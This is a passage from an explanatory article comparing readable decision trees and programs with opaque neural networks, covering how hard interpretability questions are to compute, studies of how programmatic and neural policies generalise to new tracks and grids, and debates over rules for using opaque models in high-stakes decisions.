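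3. Compute the shortest distance from every corner to the goal with a standard algorithm.
4. Build a tree that finds the agent's rectangle by repeatedly halving the list of lines, then picks the corner that gives the shortest total distance.

With 100 obstacles, there are up to 201 lines in each direction. Finding the rectangle takes about 8 tests per direction, and choosing among four corners takes 3 more, so a person could follow a decision in about 19 tests. But the lines can create about 40,000 rectangles, and the tree needs at least one leaf for each free one. The policy is simple by Mansour and colleagues' measure, which counts only the tree's depth, but nobody could read all of it. The distances stored in the tree come from a separate calculation, so a reader can see from the tree where to go but not why that way is shortest.

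The term 2ᵈ comes from the number of corners of a d-dimensional rectangle, which is four in two dimensions and 1,024 in ten. The guarantee therefore becomes weak for a robot with many joints. The theorem also assumes that the maze is known in advance. It still holds if each move fails with a fixed probability and leaves the agent where it was.

Mansour and colleagues do not claim that the result extends to harder tasks. They point out that nobody had found readable policies that rival opaque ones for Go, chess or Atari games, though such policies might exist. Coding agents have since written programs that score close to human level on the median Atari game.

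### Images, language and fine movement

Explicit functions do worst on tasks with raw or very numerous inputs and on some kinds of movement. INTERPRETER, which copies neural networks into short Python programs, matched or beat its teacher networks on 6 of 8 Atari games with trees of 64 nodes, but its inputs were object positions rather than pixels. Kohler and colleagues found that, on simulated bodies, the programs matched their teachers for Swimmer and HalfCheetah but failed to control Walker2d and Hopper, which have to keep their balance.

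For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a photograph with typical parts from the training images, such as the head of a blue jay, and adds up the similarities. Such networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. But a neural network still computes each similarity, so only the sum is readable. For language, nobody has written a short function that translates or answers questions as well as a large network.

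Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, gave a general reason to expect more cases like these. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that building human knowledge into a system helps at first, but that general methods which improve with more computing power, above all search and learning, eventually perform better. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. On this view, requiring a policy to fit on a page also imposes human ideas on a problem, and policies restricted in this way will lose more performance as computers get faster.

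However, the essay is mainly about how systems find solutions, and search and learning can also produce explicit functions. Hu and colleagues found their scheduling programs by searching through thousands of candidates, and language models that write policies are products of large-scale learning. In both cases, more computing power allows more attempts.

People still impose the limit on a function's length. If good performance depends on thousands of small regularities, as recognising a face probably does, no short function will match a large network, however long the search. The bitter lesson is therefore a good objection to short functions for such tasks, but a weaker objection to learned programs in general.

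### Which questions a computer can answer

Reading a function can reveal what it leaves out. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, but judges can't see its formula, and Rudin thinks many of them may not know about the omission.

Many functions are too long to read in full, so it matters whether software can answer questions about them. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared decision trees, linear thresholds and ReLU networks in this respect, using functions with yes-or-no inputs. Suppose a bank uses this tree:

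    if the applicant has debts:
        approve if they own a home, otherwise refuse
    else:
        approve if they have a steady job, otherwise refuse

A decision tree refuses an applicant who has debts, a job and no home. Changing either the debts or the home alone would reverse the decision. "Has debts" and "owns no home" together form a *sufficient reason*, because the tree refuses any applicant who meets both conditions, with or without a job. Of the four possible kinds of applicant with debts, the tree approves the two who own a home.

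The table shows how hard such questions are in general.

| Question | Decision tree | Linear threshold | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses the decision? | Fast | Fast | Hard (NP-complete) |
| Are these inputs a sufficient reason? | Fast | Fast | Hard (coNP-complete) |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | Hard (NP-complete) | Fast | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
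| With some inputs fixed, how many cases get a "yes"? | Fast | Hard (#P-complete) | Hard (#P-complete) |

"Fast" means the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the function's size. For the other entries, nobody knows a fast method that always works, and most computer scientists believe there is none.

The fewest changes to an applicant's answers that would reverse a decision are easy to find in a tree, because software can work upwards from the leaves. A leaf with the opposite decision needs 0 changes, and a leaf with the current decision is ruled out. At each test, keeping the applicant's actual answer adds no changes and switching it adds 1, and the software picks the option with the smaller total. It visits each test once, so a tree with 1,800 tests takes about 1,800 steps. In general, a network allows no such shortcut. Trying every combination of up to 20 changes among 100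 inputs would mean running it more than 10²⁰ times.

These results support the common belief that trees and linear functions are easier to interpret than networks, but neither simple form is always better than the other. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard even for a tree. Counting cases is easy for a tree and hard for a linear threshold function, although software can approximate that count well.

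Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that they consider only the worst case. A particular network may be easy to analyse, especially if it is small. They also show that, under a technical assumption, the smallest change is easier to find for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36.

A more serious limitation is that "fast" is relative to the size of the function. Consider a rule that approves anyone with at least 51 ticks in 101 boxes. It takes one line as a linear threshold, but a tree that tests one box at a time needs about 4 × 10²⁹ leaves, so a method that visits every leaf once is useless. Converting a network into an equivalent tree to make questions about it easier to answer has the same drawback, because the tree can be too large to store.

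Programs can lose the advantage too. A program with "and", "or" and "not" operations can compute anything a logical circuit can, so the questions in the table can be as hard to answer for programs as for networks. If loops can run without limit, no method can answer every such question for every program. Short programs in a restricted language are much easier to check. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes PROPEL, a system that learned programs for driving a simulated racing car. A solver proved in 0.49 seconds that one of these programs had a smoothness property.

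Even a quick answer to such a question covers only one decision, not a whole episode.

### New tracks and larger grids

Researchers have often reported that programs generalise better than networks. In 2018, Verma and colleagues' racing programs completed tracks they had not been trained on, while all three neural policies crashed. PROPEL's programs also crashed less often than neural policies on new tracks, although its developers saw much room for improvement. In *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, LEAPS learned to climb stairs and escape mazes on grids of at most 12 by 12 cells. Its programs scored a perfect 1.00 on 100-by-100 grids, where the neural policies scored between 0.00 and 0.04.

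Rajabpour, Aghakasiri, Zilles and Lelis re-examined such results in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*. They suspected that the racing programs coped with new tracks because they drove slowly. To test this, they changed the reward for the neural policies. For a car that points along the track, it simplifies to

reward = speed × (β − distance from the centre line)

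The original setting was β = 1. With β = 0.5, going faster no longer increases the reward once the car is more than 0.5 from the centre line, which strengthens the incentive to slow down. Lap times in the table are in minutes and seconds.

| Track | Program | Network, β = 1 | Network, β = 0.5 | Cautious networks that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 | – |
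| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | Crashed | 1:48 | 76% |
| E-Road | 1:51 | Crashed | 1:54 | 69% |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 | – |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | Crashed | 3:13 | 100% |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | Crashed | 2:46 | 100% |

Most of the cautious networks handled the new tracks, so generalising did not require a program. But the percentages exclude networks that never learned the training track. Only 13 of 30 learned G-Track-1 and 4 of 15 learned Aalborg, so each of the two 100% scores is based on four networks.

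Rajabpour and colleagues suspect that the programs would also crash on new tracks if they were as fast as the original networks on the training tracks. They did not test this, but it fits Hein and colleagues' experiments, in which neural policies apparently exploited errors in the predicted world and short formulas did not. A policy can benefit from being too simple to exploit its training environment fully, and a more cautious reward seems to offer similar protection.

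On the grid tasks, the important difference was in the inputs. A LEAPS program can check only the cells next to the robot, while one of the original networks received the whole grid. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a small network the same local checks as the program, plus the robot's last action, which matters because a robot going up a staircase can see the same surroundings as one coming down. Each table cell shows the average return on the small training grid, followed by the average return on the 100 by 100 grid.

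| Task | LEAPS program | Network, whole grid | Network, local checks and last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stair climbing | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.01 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.29 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45 → 0.00 | 0.90 → 0.00 | 0.59 → 0.04 |

The small network did at least as well as the programs on every task, on both grid sizes. A robot that sees only its surroundings can learn to follow the right-hand wall, which works in a maze of any size. In the earlier LEAPS experiments, decision trees copied from a network with VIPER scored 0.00 on the large staircase and 0.10 on the large maze. These trees are explicit policies too, so a readable form may not be enough for a policy to generalise.

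A short program uses few inputs by default, whereas the designer of a network has to know which ones to remove. This is convenient in car racing, where the search itself settled on 2 of 29 sensors for the accelerator. In the grid tasks, however, the people who designed the programming language had already chosen the local checks, and they could have applied the same useful restriction to a network.

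A third task gave a mixed result. A car had to leave a parking space with a gap of 12 to 13.5 units in training and 11 to 12 in the test. Programs that switch between steps such as "forward left" and "back right" solved 26% of the training cases and 16% of the test cases, while neural policies solved 86% and 18%. The programs' success rate fell much less, but mainly because it was already low in training. However, 2 of the 30 programs solved all 100 test cases, and none of the 15 neural policies did.

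Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to generalise better on tasks that need a kind of memory that networks struggle to learn. They built a maze with few walls, where following a wall doesn't help. A language model wrote a program that uses breadth-first search, which keeps a queue of places to explore and works on a maze of any size. The program scored 1.00 on grids of 20 by 20 and 100 by 100, while a network with memory scored 0.09 and 0.11. But the program comes from a single run, and breadth-first search is a textbook algorithm the language model had very likely seen in training. The search also assumes the agent can jump between distant cells, so the comparison may not be fair to the network.

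### Who has to justify what

Rudin has proposed two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter rule would ban an opaque model whenever an equally accurate readable one exists. The weaker rule would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report the accuracy of readable methods on the same task.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) states the strict rule as a requirement that the organisation prove no readable model has similar accuracy, and expects that opaque models would rarely qualify. Such a proof is hardly ever possible, since a failed search may only mean that nobody searched well enough. The weaker rule requires only a comparison, so it would make sense even in fields where readable functions are much worse. Rudin concedes that readable models can take more expertise and computing time to build, and that a strict rule could discourage companies from useful work if regulators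 applied it too widely.

Some researchers would rather keep the opaque model and study it. Leo Breiman, the statistician who invented random forests, wrote in 2001 that "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods." He thought that a simple model that fits the data badly can mislead people about the world, and that an accurate random forest is a better guide to which variables matter.

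*Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) traces how a vision network combines detectors for wheels and windows into a detector for cars. If networks consist of such understandable parts, replacing a network with a short rule would discard knowledge that people could have learned from it. But finding a car detector in a driving policy doesn't by itself show when the policy will brake.

Rudin's objection that explanations must be wrong somewhere applies to explanations that try to reproduce the whole model. A more limited statement can be exactly right. For example, a proof that a network never exceeds a speed limit holds for every input the proof covers, even though it leaves most of the network's behaviour unexplained.

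Anyone who studies an opaque model from the outside also needs a way to tell good descriptions of it from bad ones. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, test a description by using it to predict the model's output. If the description gives a curve for each input, they use the curves to look up the effect of each input value for a new person, add the effects and compare the total with the model's output. They adjust only the overall level, so a good score has to come from the description itself.

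Selbæk and Hammer found that curves of each input's average effect worked slightly better than SHAP when the inputs were unrelated, but SHAP did better on real data with related inputs. They also deliberately damaged some explanations to test whether measures of explanation quality would detect it. Some established measures gave the damaged explanations better scores than the intact ones, so a team relying on those measures could choose the worse description of its model.
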